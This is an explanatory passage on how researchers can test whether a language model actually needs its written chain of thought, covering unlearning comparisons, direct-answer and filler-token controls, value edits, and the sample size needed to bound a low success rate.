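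A researcher could compare the accounts by making the model unlearn a fact but leaving that fact in the written chain. If the model still answers correctly with the chain but fails without it, the text is supplying the fact. No published example of this test was found. The test would not suit the problem with A, B and C, because its values come from the question and not from the weights. Tutek and colleagues also note that factual information is easier to unlearn than arithmetic reasoning.

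### The smallest sufficient set of measurements

To claim that a model did or did not need its reasoning tokens on a task, a study needs at least four measurements on the same questions:

- accuracy with the model's own chain of thought
- accuracy when the model must answer in one forward pass, after examples or training that give it practice in doing so
- accuracy when neutral filler of the same length replaces the chain
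- how often a value edit produces the answer it implies, compared with how often that answer appears when the model continues from the same point without an edit

If direct answers are as accurate as answers after a chain on each question, the chain's tokens were not necessary, even if value edits show that the model normally uses them. If the chain gives high accuracy while direct answers and answers after filler are both near the guessing rate, this model needed the content of its tokens. If filler works as well as the chain, the model needed the extra positions but not the words. Value edits show whether the model used particular written results, which the three accuracy figures cannot show.

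A researcher would need about 300 independent attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that a model's direct success rate is below 0.01, the threshold that Bürger and colleagues use for necessity. Researchers who claim that the model had its answer before writing need to change the early hidden states while holding the text fixed, and those who attribute the need for tokens to serial depth need to vary the number of steps.
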